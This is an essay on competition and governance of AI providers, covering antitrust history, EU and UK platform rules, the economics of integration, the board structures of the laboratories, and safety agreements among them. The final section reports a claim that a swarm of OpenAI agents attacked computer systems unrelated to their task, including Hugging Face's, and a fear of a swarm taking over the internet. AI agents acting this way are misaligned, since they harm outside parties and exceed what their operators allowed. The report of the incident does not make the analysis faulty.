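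In 1909 the Supreme Court weakened the clause by holding that a railway could still carry the coal of a company whose shares it owned. Railways could therefore comply by putting their mines into separate companies. The government won some later cases, including one in 1920 that forced the Reading railway and its coal company to separate.

A similar clause for AI would face the same difficulty with minority stakes. If it barred cloud companies from selling models they had developed or owned, Google could not sell Gemini through its own cloud, but Amazon could keep selling Claude because it has only a minority stake in Anthropic. If the clause also covered shareholdings, Amazon would have to choose between its stake and its sales of Claude. A forced sale would at least be practical, since Anthropic's shares now trade on the Nasdaq, but it would not cancel Anthropic's commitments to buy computing.

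The break-up of AT&T went further. MCI, a rival in long-distance calls, needed AT&T's local networks to reach its customers, and complained that AT&T gave it worse connections than its own service got. The Justice Department sued in 1974, arguing in effect that regulation had failed to stop this. Under a settlement that took effect in 1984, AT&T handed its local networks to seven regional companies. These companies had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms and could not sell most long-distance service themselves.

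AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to about half by the mid-1990s. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found that US telecommunications patenting rose after the breakup, mainly because of companies outside the old Bell System. This is some of the best evidence that separation can work.

It also took a lot of supervision. A federal judge spent twelve years deciding which businesses the regional companies could enter, and they asked for hundreds of exceptions. Congress replaced the arrangement in 1996. By the end of 2006, one of the seven regional companies had bought three of the others and AT&T itself.

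The settlement had a fairly clear line to follow, since local exchanges and long-distance cables are separate equipment. Separating a model from an application is harder, because a provider can train the model to do what the application used to do.

### Microsoft and Google in the American courts

Microsoft's treatment of Netscape in the 1990s is a closer parallel to AI. Netscape's browser ran on many operating systems. If programmers had begun to write for the browser instead of Windows, customers could have left Windows more easily. Microsoft responded by bundling its own browser with Windows and pressing computer makers not to promote Netscape's.

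A judge ordered Microsoft's break-up in 2000. The following year an appeals court agreed that the company had illegally protected its monopoly but threw out the order. Microsoft then settled. It had to let computer makers promote rival software, disclose the interfaces that some of its own programs used to work with Windows, and license the protocols that linked Windows computers to servers. Its documentation of those protocols was so poor that the court extended its supervision of the company, which ended only in 2011.

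Internet Explorer's share of browser use fell from more than 90% in the early 2000s to less than half by the end of 2010, as Firefox and then Google's Chrome grew. Netscape had disappeared by then. The settlement probably helped by making it riskier for Microsoft to retaliate, but Firefox and Chrome were good products and might have succeeded anyway.

A federal court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to order Google to sell Chrome. He banned exclusive contracts, including those for the Gemini assistant, and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. He allowed the payments to continue, and cited new competition from AI chatbots as a reason for restraint.

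A second judge, Leonie Brinkema, declined in September 2026 to break up Google's advertising technology business. Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz* reports that she chose conduct rules to limit how far Google can favour itself. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, objects that both judges found Google had broken the law but let it keep the means of doing so. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

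It is too early to say what the search remedies have achieved. The government has appealed against the part that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint that the Justice Department is reading measures into the order that the court never intended. Both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, more than six years after the government sued. Windsurf lost its models within days, so a remedy on this timetable would come too late to help a firm in its position.

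### The EU's gatekeeper rules

The EU wrote the Digital Markets Act (DMA) to avoid such delays by setting duties in advance for gatekeepers, the platforms that businesses must go through to reach customers. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) lists the numerical tests. The company must have an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion. The service must also have had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years.

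A gatekeeper may not rank its own services above rivals' without justification or use business customers' private data to compete with them. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for a repeated breach. After three findings of breach in eight years, the European Commission can consider structural remedies, such as making the company sell a business.

By April 2026 the European Commission had named seven gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act and opened seven investigations into breaches. It had fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, and closed one other case after Apple changed its practices. In a review that month, it concluded that the law was working and needed no amendment. It cited alternative app stores, growing use of rival browsers and more than 40 companies that had used the new rights to move data. These gains are real but modest, and the Commission was assessing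 a law it enforces itself. It acknowledged that some gatekeepers had complied in ways that could delay or limit the law's effect.

The European Commission first fined Google under the Digital Markets Act in July. *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) describes two decisions, one of which fined Google €460 million for displaying its own shopping, hotel and other results more prominently than competitors'. Together the fines came to about 0.25% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue, and Google may be more worried about the threat of a third finding.

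Tech Policy Press' *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine* traces the ban on self-preferencing to a competition case about Google's shopping service. That case took seven years to reach a fine, from 2010 to 2017. The equivalent case under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) took only 28 months, but some AI models are released and retired in less time. The fines also left open how Google should apply the ruling to AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results.

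### Whether the rules reach AI assistants and cloud services

The European Commission has applied the DMA to AI mainly through services the Act already covered. On Android phones, Gemini could do things that rival assistants could not, such as start at a spoken command and act inside other apps. *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) orders Google to open these features to rivals, and users should see the changes from July 2027. From January 2027, Google must also share anonymised search data with competitors, including AI chatbots that offer search.

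The order leaves Google some discretion. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) notes that rivals can use five of the features only after passing a certification process that Google runs. Google has a fair reason to check programs that can read messages and book taxis, but it also has an interest in how strict the checks are.

Standalone assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude were not gatekeepers under the DMA in early December 2026. The difficulty is more how to categorise them than how large they are. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the EU users of ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million, over three times the DMA's threshold. In August the Commission brought ChatGPT under the strictest part of a different law, the Digital Services Act, on the basis of that function. That law requires audits and risk assessments but doesn't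 stop OpenAI from favouring its own products.

The DMA applies only to listed kinds of service, including the "virtual assistant", a category lawmakers wrote with Alexa and Siri in mind. Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* explains that such an assistant must give access to other services or control connected devices. A chatbot that only answers questions might fail this test, but an agent that books appointments probably passes it. The Commission is still considering whether such products qualify. Even if it decides they do, the triage software firm would benefit little, because it buys access to a model and doesn't need to reach anyone through ChatGPT.

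Cloud services were already on the list, but none had met the numerical tests, partly because business contracts make individual users hard to count. The Commission can designate a service that doesn't meet those tests if it is an important gateway with an entrenched position. It first did this for cloud services on 8 December 2026, when it designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. Both have six months to comply.

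The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) found in June, as part of its reasoning, that the two companies' AI tools and partnerships had become decisive when customers chose a cloud. This is a good reason to examine the investments in laboratories together with the cloud market. However, Kirkwood points out that few of the DMA's duties were written for cloud computing. Those on data portability and switching between software services fit best, and the Commission is still investigating whether it needs others.

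Before the decision, *Clouded Judgment*, from the American law and economics think tank ICLE, argued that the Commission was confusing size with control of a gateway. The objection has some force for a hospital, which can rent computing from Amazon without Amazon standing between it and its patients, but less for a software firm that runs its product in Amazon's cloud and sells it through Amazon's marketplace. *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon will challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft objects that the Commission left out Google Cloud.

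The UK has moved more cautiously. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" and then write rules for it. In July 2025 an inquiry group recommended that the CMA investigate whether to give Amazon and Microsoft this status for their cloud services. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* reports that the CMA's board declined in March 2026 and investigated Microsoft's business software instead. In October the CMA proposed designating that software, with a final decision due by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) reports that the CMA kept open the option of a cloud investigation.

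The Microsoft case could matter to a British hospital sooner than the cloud would. The Next Web's *The CMA opens its fourth Strategic Market Status case into Microsoft* reports that the CMA is asking whether rival AI tools can connect to Microsoft's software, and whether the default settings for Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, shut them out. If hospital staff write letters in Word and hold meetings in Teams, a rival record-keeping model is of little use to them unless it works in those programs.

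### The case for integration

A company that makes both a model and the tool that uses it can sometimes charge less than two separate companies would. Suppose a coding tool priced at $p a month attracts (100 − p) thousand subscribers, and running the model costs $20 a month for each subscriber. The tool itself costs nothing to run, and no other model is good enough.

| Arrangement | Laboratory's charge to the tool maker | Price to subscribers | Subscribers | Combined monthly profit |
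|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company owns both | None | $60 | 40,000 | $1.6m |
| Separate laboratory and one tool maker | $60 | $80 | 20,000 | $1.2m |
| Separate laboratory and many tool makers | $60 | $60 | 40,000 | $1.6m |

If one company owns both the laboratory and the tool maker, its most profitable price is $60. If they are separate and neither has a competitor, the laboratory adds its markup and the tool maker adds another on top, so the price rises to $80 and half the subscribers leave. Economists call this double marginalisation. Competition among tool makers removes the second markup, so separation would do much less harm in a market with many coding tools than in a market with a single strong one.

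The last row of the table also supports a well-known argument against intervention. The laboratory already earns the full $1.6 million by charging competing tool makers $60, so it gains nothing by driving them out. The argument holds only if the tool makers need that laboratory's model. Many coding tools let developers choose among several laboratories' models, and a tool that sends each task to the cheapest adequate model makes it harder for any laboratory to raise its price. A laboratory could then fear an independent tool for the same reason Microsoft feared Netscape.

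Evidence from other industries mostly favours integration. The economists Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade reviewed it in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (2007) and concluded that when companies choose to integrate, consumers usually benefit too. A 1974 Maryland law forced a separation by barring oil refiners from running their own petrol stations, and later research found higher prices at the stations they had to give up. Petrol stations had plenty of local competitors, though, and the case for separation is stronger where an input has only two or three suppliers.

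### A laboratory that builds its next model with its own coding tool

Coding tools are a hard case for separation because a laboratory can be its own customer. Its engineers use the tool to write the software that trains the next model, and when the tool fails at a task, they can turn the failure into a training exercise for the model. The laboratory also sells the tool to outside developers who don't compete with it, and to software companies that may sell their own coding tools.

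A regulator could separate the sales business fairly easily. The laboratory would hand the tool's code, brand and customers to a new company, which would buy model access at the same price as its competitors. The laboratory would lose its profit on the tool but keep its revenue from the model. Developers might pay more for a while if the new company had few strong rivals.

A separation rule could not sensibly forbid a laboratory to use a coding tool. The commodities clause let railways carry supplies for their own use, and a similar exception would let the laboratory keep a private version of the tool, which might soon become better than anything on sale. Separation would stop the laboratory from competing with the toolmakers it supplies, but would do little to limit any research lead the private tool gave it over other laboratories.

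How much the laboratory would lose from separation depends partly on the value of customers' sessions with the tool. If Goldstein and Salib are right that user data now matters little, the laboratory could build its own exercises and would lose little. If the sessions matter more than they think, separation would slow the laboratory down, but it would also remove an advantage that rivals can't match. The new company could then sell the sessions to every laboratory, with its customers' consent.

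The harder problem is that the line between the model and the products built on it would move. A coding tool selects the files the model sees, runs its commands and checks the results. A laboratory could train the model to do more of this itself and sell the whole service through its API. The regulator would then have to decide whether each new model had become a coding tool, much as a judge once had to decide what counted as a long-distance call.

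A ban on self-preferencing would disrupt the research less and could address the dispute over subscriptions. Suppose a heavy user's work costs $500 a month at API prices, but the laboratory covers it in a $200 subscription to its own tool. At an 85% gross margin, serving that user costs the laboratory $75, so it makes $125. An independent tool paying API prices would lose $300 if it charged the same $200. Under an equal-treatment rule, the laboratory could either offer the independent tool the same flat rate or raise its own price to $500. Developers would much prefer the cheaper rate, so the rule would need to specify which option it requires.

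The laboratory would have a partial defence. Its subscription may be cheap because most subscribers use little, and its own tool may waste fewer tokens. A regulator could allow a discount for savings that the laboratory could demonstrate, if makers of other tools could get the same discount by meeting the same limits.

Britain tried a remedy for its telephone network that fell between a conduct rule and a break-up. In 2006 BT put its local lines into a division called Openreach, which had its own staff and restrictions on sharing information, and which had to serve BT and its competitors on the same terms. Within a few years competitors were using those lines to serve millions of homes, although the regulator had also pushed down the price of renting them.

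A laboratory could divide its coding business in the same way. The people who sell the tool would get new models on the same day as outside customers, and could not see how much those customers used or paid. The researchers could keep using the tool and learning from it. This would cost far less than a break-up and would work just as well for triage. But somebody would have to check that staff on each side kept to the rules, and both sides would still answer to the same chief executive.

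## Who controls the provider from within

A provider's chief executive answers to a board of directors, so whoever chooses the directors has final authority over prices, safety limits and which models to retire. In most companies the shareholders elect the board, with votes in proportion to their shares. None of the four laboratories below works quite like that, and outside investors cannot outvote the people in control at any of them.

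| Provider | Who elects and removes directors | Who can sue over a public purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (listed) | A trust controls four of seven seats, the founders' special share the other three | Shareholders with $2 million of shares |
| OpenAI (private) | A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | Shareholders with 2% of shares, and state attorneys general for the foundation |
| Google DeepMind (part of Alphabet, listed) | Alphabet's founders have just over half of Alphabet's votes | Nobody, as Alphabet has no such duty |
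| xAI (part of SpaceX, listed) | Elon Musk, with 84% of SpaceX's votes | Nobody, as xAI gave up its benefit status |

### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, states that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The hospital group's patients are presumably among the people affected.

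The duty is easy to meet, because a director's decision only has to be informed, free of conflicts of interest and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If keeping an old triage model running for another year would cost the provider $50 million, the board could probably either pay or refuse and still satisfy the law. The status mainly protects directors who give up profit for the public's sake, and rarely requires them to do so.

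The patients couldn't sue anyway, because only shareholders can enforce the duty. Those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million of shares if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, 2% of the company would have cost about $28 billion, while $2 million would have bought about 24,000 shares. The hospital group could qualify by buying shares worth one year's AI bill, but it would still have to persuade a judge that no sensible board would have done what Anthropic's did.

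A company can also drop its benefit corporation status. Since 2020, Delaware has required only board approval and a simple majority of shareholder votes to do so, unless the company's charter requires more. xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped the status by May 2024, but the change attracted little attention until CNBC reported it in August 2025. By then, xAI's founder, Elon Musk, had been suing OpenAI for more than a year, alleging that it had abandoned its public purpose.

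### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic has acknowledged that public benefit corporation status lets directors consider the public without making them accountable to it, and created its Long-Term Benefit Trust partly for that reason. The trust holds a single share that carries no claim on profits but lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), one of those four seats needs additional approval, so the trust can choose freely for only three.

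The seven co-founders control the other seats. They jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the general vote. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) puts their ordinary holdings at about 240 million shares each, or roughly a tenth of the company in total. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use the special share, its votes split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The share lapses once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days.

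Some evidence favours founder control. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But investors accept weak voting rights more readily from the companies they most want to own, so the companies' success may explain the founders' control as much as the reverse.

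Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the offering, but their shares carry no general vote. They have influence through contracts instead. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google could make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. Zinner points out that the existence of such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them as pressure. The rights still matter to a board considering whether to delay a model for safety reasons, because a delay lowers revenue and Anthropic has to pay about $70.7 billion on its commitments in the twelve months after September 2026. The $117 billion it kept from the share sale makes that problem less urgent.

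The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. In October 2026 the four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, as none of the four became known for work on AI safety.

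*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust advises, and it can replace directors. It also has a right to advance notice of some important decisions, which *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) describes as part of the original design. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that these decisions included any transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. A plan to retire the hospital group's triage model would probably not require notice.

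Even the trust's board majority has not been continuous. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that trust-appointed directors had become a majority of the board. One of them resigned in May, and by early October the trust still hadn't filled the seat. That left its appointees as three of six directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. There is no sign that the board ever split that way, but for about five months the founders had more power than the charter suggested.

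The stock market listing weakened investors by ending the right of preferred shareholders to elect one director. The founders' share now decides that seat too. But the listing also gave investors and the public more information about how Anthropic works. A few days before the S-1 appeared, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still objected that outsiders could not read the terms of a trust able to fill the board and block important decisions.

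Nasdaq's rules usually require independent directors to nominate new directors, but they exempt companies with a controlling shareholder. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. The trustees must notify that committee before they appoint a new trustee, so a senior executive learns in advance who will be choosing the company's directors.

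Once the founders' share lapses, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year. Even a hostile investor who won every seat that shareholders elect would hold only three of the seven, because the trust would still fill the other four. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the share lapses. Until then, on his reading, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees agree.

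### Why OpenAI's board lost in 2023

Until 2025 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI outright. Investors in its commercial arm could not elect directors, and the company advised them to treat their investment as a donation. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed the president, Greg Brockman, as chairman. Altman and Brockman were the other two directors. In its statement, the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples.

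Nobody had a legal way to reverse the OpenAI board's decision to dismiss Sam Altman. Microsoft learned of it only minutes before the public did, but it had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, ran OpenAI's models on its own computers and had rights to much of the technology. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

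The board could dismiss a chief executive but couldn't make anyone work for the next one. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so staff could leave at once. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale would have let them cash in shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. If they had all gone, the directors would have kept control of an organisation with hardly anyone left to build models. In Hirschman's terms, the employees could exit unusually easily, so the board couldn't ignore their complaint. A hospital group that needs months to change models lacks this leverage because it can't leave quickly.

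Altman was back within five days. The directors might have done better if they had explained their decision more fully, chosen a successor whom the staff already supported, and spoken to Microsoft in advance. A different board could avoid these failures of preparation, but the company would still depend on its staff and on one supplier of computing.

Three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal left the board. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chairman. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that the previous board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board, which also announced new governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. None of these changes would make it easier to dismiss a popular chief executive.

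Fortune (2026) discusses a Harvard paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter on bodies that guard a company's mission and can override its investors. By this count, only three companies have had one: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed by contract to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission, but Unilever controlled the money and the management. In 2022 it sold the Israeli business over the board's objections, and in 2025 the board accused it of dismissing Ben & Jerry's chief executive over his support for political activism.

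Anthropic's charter gives a formal role to much the same coalition that defeated OpenAI's board. If trust-appointed directors dismissed Dario Amodei against the wishes of the founders and staff, those two groups could overrule the trust by vote instead of threatening to quit. This might prevent the kind of turmoil OpenAI went through, but it also makes the trust weakest when the founders and employees agree and are wrong, which is when an outside check would be most useful.

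### What the attorneys general required

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation. Investors had pushed for the change even though they had no votes. SoftBank, for instance, led a $40 billion investment that it could have halved if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

The foundation is a charity, so state attorneys general can go to court to protect its assets and purpose. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it is based, had investigated the plan for a year or more. They agreed not to oppose it on several conditions:

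- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' returns.
- A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair stays off the company's board but can attend its meetings.
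- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors had to be people who did not also sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI gives the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

Bonta also secured a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California.

The second condition is much stricter than the ordinary duty of a benefit corporation, which would let directors trade some safety for profit. Someone still has to decide which questions concern safety. Releasing a model that could help make a weapon clearly does, but retiring one that a hospital relies on could easily be treated as a commercial matter.

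The fifth condition is surprisingly weak. At the restructuring, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were supervising themselves. The two outsiders can question decisions but can't outvote the others. The foundation's wealth is also largely in OpenAI shares, so it would have less to give away if its safety committee stopped a profitable model.

Attorneys general are usually elected politicians, and politics can influence their decisions. In 2002 the charitable trust that controls Hershey, the chocolate company, decided to sell its stake, and Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to block the sale because it might hurt the town of Hershey. The trust gave up and the shares fell to $65. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), Jonathan Klick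 and Robert Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, though Hershey's factory workers may have thought the sale was worth blocking.

Private citizens have had less success. Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, sued to remove Altman and undo the conversion. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that a judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that Musk had filed too late. The following month, OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing. A listing would leave the foundation's right to appoint directors in place unless OpenAI changed its charter. It would lower the holding required for a shareholder lawsuit to $2 million of shares and force OpenAI to publish its finances. The share price would also react to board decisions within minutes, and if the board dismissed Altman again,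 the price would fall before the directors had named a successor.

### Laboratories inside larger companies

Google DeepMind has no separate shareholders. Alphabet appoints its managers and can replace them. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half of the company's votes at its 2025 annual meeting. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years asking for a legal structure that would give it more independence, until Google ended the talks.

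In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of independent reviewers to oversee its health work, which included an app that warned doctors at London's Royal Free Hospital about kidney injuries. The reviewers were free to publish criticism and did so. In November 2018 Google announced that it would take over the health team, and the panel ended. A parent company can abolish any oversight its subsidiary has invited, unless a contract or a law prevents it.

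Alphabet's shareholders can sue its directors for neglecting their ordinary duties to the company. In 2025 Alphabet settled one such case, over its antitrust troubles, by promising to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years. That is a real sanction, but the shareholders had to argue that breaking competition law had harmed Alphabet. Shareholders suing over harm to patients would similarly have to argue that it had harmed the company.

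A shareholder in SpaceX, which owns xAI, may not be able to sue on the company's behalf. SpaceX is a Texas company, and since 2025 Texas has let listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the shares before they can bring such a suit. In a company worth $1 trillion, 3% would be a $30 billion holding. Musk can elect the board without anyone else's support, so it is hard to imagine the directors dismissing him as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Customers at least know that the decisions are Musk's, but they would find it hard to appeal against them.

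### Foundations that own companies

Northern Europe has many companies that belong to foundations, and some are a century old. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, owns about 28% of the drug maker Novo Nordisk but has about 77% of its votes. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen and colleagues, found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other Danish companies. Earlier work by Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies were about as profitable as other listed companies. Founders tend to leave healthy companies to foundations, which may explain some of the longer survival.

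Novo Nordisk also shows that a foundation can win a dispute with a board. In October 2025, after the company had lost ground in the market for weight-loss drugs, the foundation demanded a bigger change of directors than the board wanted. The chairman and six other directors left, and the foundation's chairman took over. The company kept its factories and patents through the dispute, whereas OpenAI's most valuable assets in 2023 were employees who could leave for Microsoft.

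A hospital that wants its supplier to exist in ten years benefits from a long-lived owner. But the foundation acted to restore Novo Nordisk's commercial position, so the case is little evidence of whether a foundation would sacrifice profit to protect the public. OpenAI's foundation has the same mixture of motives. Anthropic's trustees hold no shares, so they have less reason to favour profit, though they also have less at stake if they fail to act.

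### Seats for workers, customers and the public

Under Germany's system of co-determination, workers in companies with more than 2,000 employees elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints the executives. The chairman, whom shareholders can choose, has a tie-breaking vote. In companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, workers usually elect a third of the board.

Economists feared that workers with board seats would demand higher wages once investors had paid for the company's machinery. A change in the law allowed a good test of this. From August 1994, newly incorporated stock corporations no longer had to give workers a third of the seats, while slightly older ones still did. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared the two groups and found that board seats had no effect on wages, and that companies required to provide them invested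 more. Giving workers half the seats may cost shareholders more. In *Capital, Labor, and the Firm* (2004), Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid found that companies where workers had half the seats traded at a 31% discount to those where they had a third. But only the largest companies are required to give workers half the seats, so the effect of the seats is difficult to separate from the effect of size.

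Worker directors at an AI laboratory could hear about a dangerous shortcut before outsiders did, and the law could protect them from dismissal for raising it. But employees with valuable shares are poorly suited to represent the public. OpenAI's staff backed their chief executive almost unanimously in 2023, so worker seats on that board would probably have saved his job sooner.

Customers could elect directors too. Banks own SWIFT, the network that carries their payment instructions, and fill its board. This gives them a say over prices and standards, though SWIFT still cut off Iranian banks in 2012 when EU law required it, much as Anthropic had to cut off its customers in June 2026. For the hospital group, a seat shared with hundreds of other hospitals might be less useful than it sounds. Directors owe their duty to the company and have to keep its secrets, so the hospitals' director might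 learn in January that the provider would withdraw a triage model in June and be unable to tell them. A customer council with a right to six months' notice would be more useful, and providers could set one up without changing a charter.

Government-appointed directors have failed to prevent insider abuse before. From 1864 the US president appointed five directors to the board of the Union Pacific railway, who were barred from owning its shares. Insiders still arranged for the railway to overpay Crédit Mobilier, a construction company they controlled, and bribed congressmen with its stock. The government's directors were outnumbered three to one and relied on the insiders for information. A public director at an AI company would need staff and the right to inspect models, but an outside supervisor with the same resources might do the job with less confusion about whose interests they represent.

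### Capping or redirecting profits

OpenAI capped investors' returns in 2019. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and anything above the caps went to the nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The nonprofit now has a fixed stake, plus a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

A hypothetical example shows what the foundation gained and lost. It assumes the investors' caps totalled $500 billion and compares the nonprofit's claim with a plain 26% stake.

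| Total value of the company | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $400bn | $0 | $104bn |
| $600bn | $100bn | $156bn |
| $2,000bn | $1,500bn | $520bn |

The caps are worth more than the stake only above about $676 billion. They are therefore insurance against one company collecting an enormous share of the gains from AI, and OpenAI gave up most of that insurance when such an outcome had become easier to imagine. It would probably have raised less money if it had kept the caps.

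Anthropic redirects wealth without a cap. It has put about 5% of its shares, worth roughly $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund, and each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. But the value of these gifts depends on the share price, so the recipients benefit when Anthropic charges more.

Likewise, OpenAI's old profit caps limited what investors could keep, not what the company could charge. If a provider overcharged the hospital group by $1 million, a profit cap might send that money to a charity instead of a shareholder, but the hospitals would still have to pay it.

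## Agreements among providers and shared standards bodies

If one provider's board delays a model for safety reasons, customers may buy from a less careful rival. Providers could avoid this by agreeing to slow down together, but competitors who agree to hold back their products are doing what a cartel does.

Suppose two laboratories would each make $10 billion from their next models. Accidents would cost a laboratory $3 billion on average if it released now, but $1 billion if it spent three more months testing. If only one waited, it would lose $4 billion of business to the other. The table shows what the first laboratory would make in each case.

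| First laboratory | If the second tests | If the second releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | $9bn | $5bn |
| Releases now | $11bn | $7bn |

Each laboratory makes $2 billion more by releasing now, whatever the other does. So both release and make $7 billion each, although a binding agreement to test would have given them $9 billion each. Accidents would also hurt people outside the companies, so the public might gain even more from the agreement than the laboratories would.

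Even if the extra tests were useless, a three-month delay would let each laboratory sell its old model for longer without a better one to compete with. If that were worth $2 billion to each in higher prices, the laboratories would have just as much reason to sign, and customers such as the hospital group would pay those prices. Someone who saw only the agreement could not tell whether the tests were useful.

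An agreement's membership also doesn't show whether its purpose is to stop a race or to form a cartel. An agreement can stop a race only if it includes nearly every laboratory that could take the lead, and a cartel also works best when it includes every competitor. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive nearly all of what businesses spend on API access, so a pact among those three would suit either purpose.

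### The call to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

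Under Dario Amodei's three-step proposal, Anthropic would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, whatever its rivals did. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. The third step would be agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought the second step would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally risky. He wanted a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss safety without officials having to attend, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

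Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, also agreed within hours. None of these replies committed a company to a later release date.

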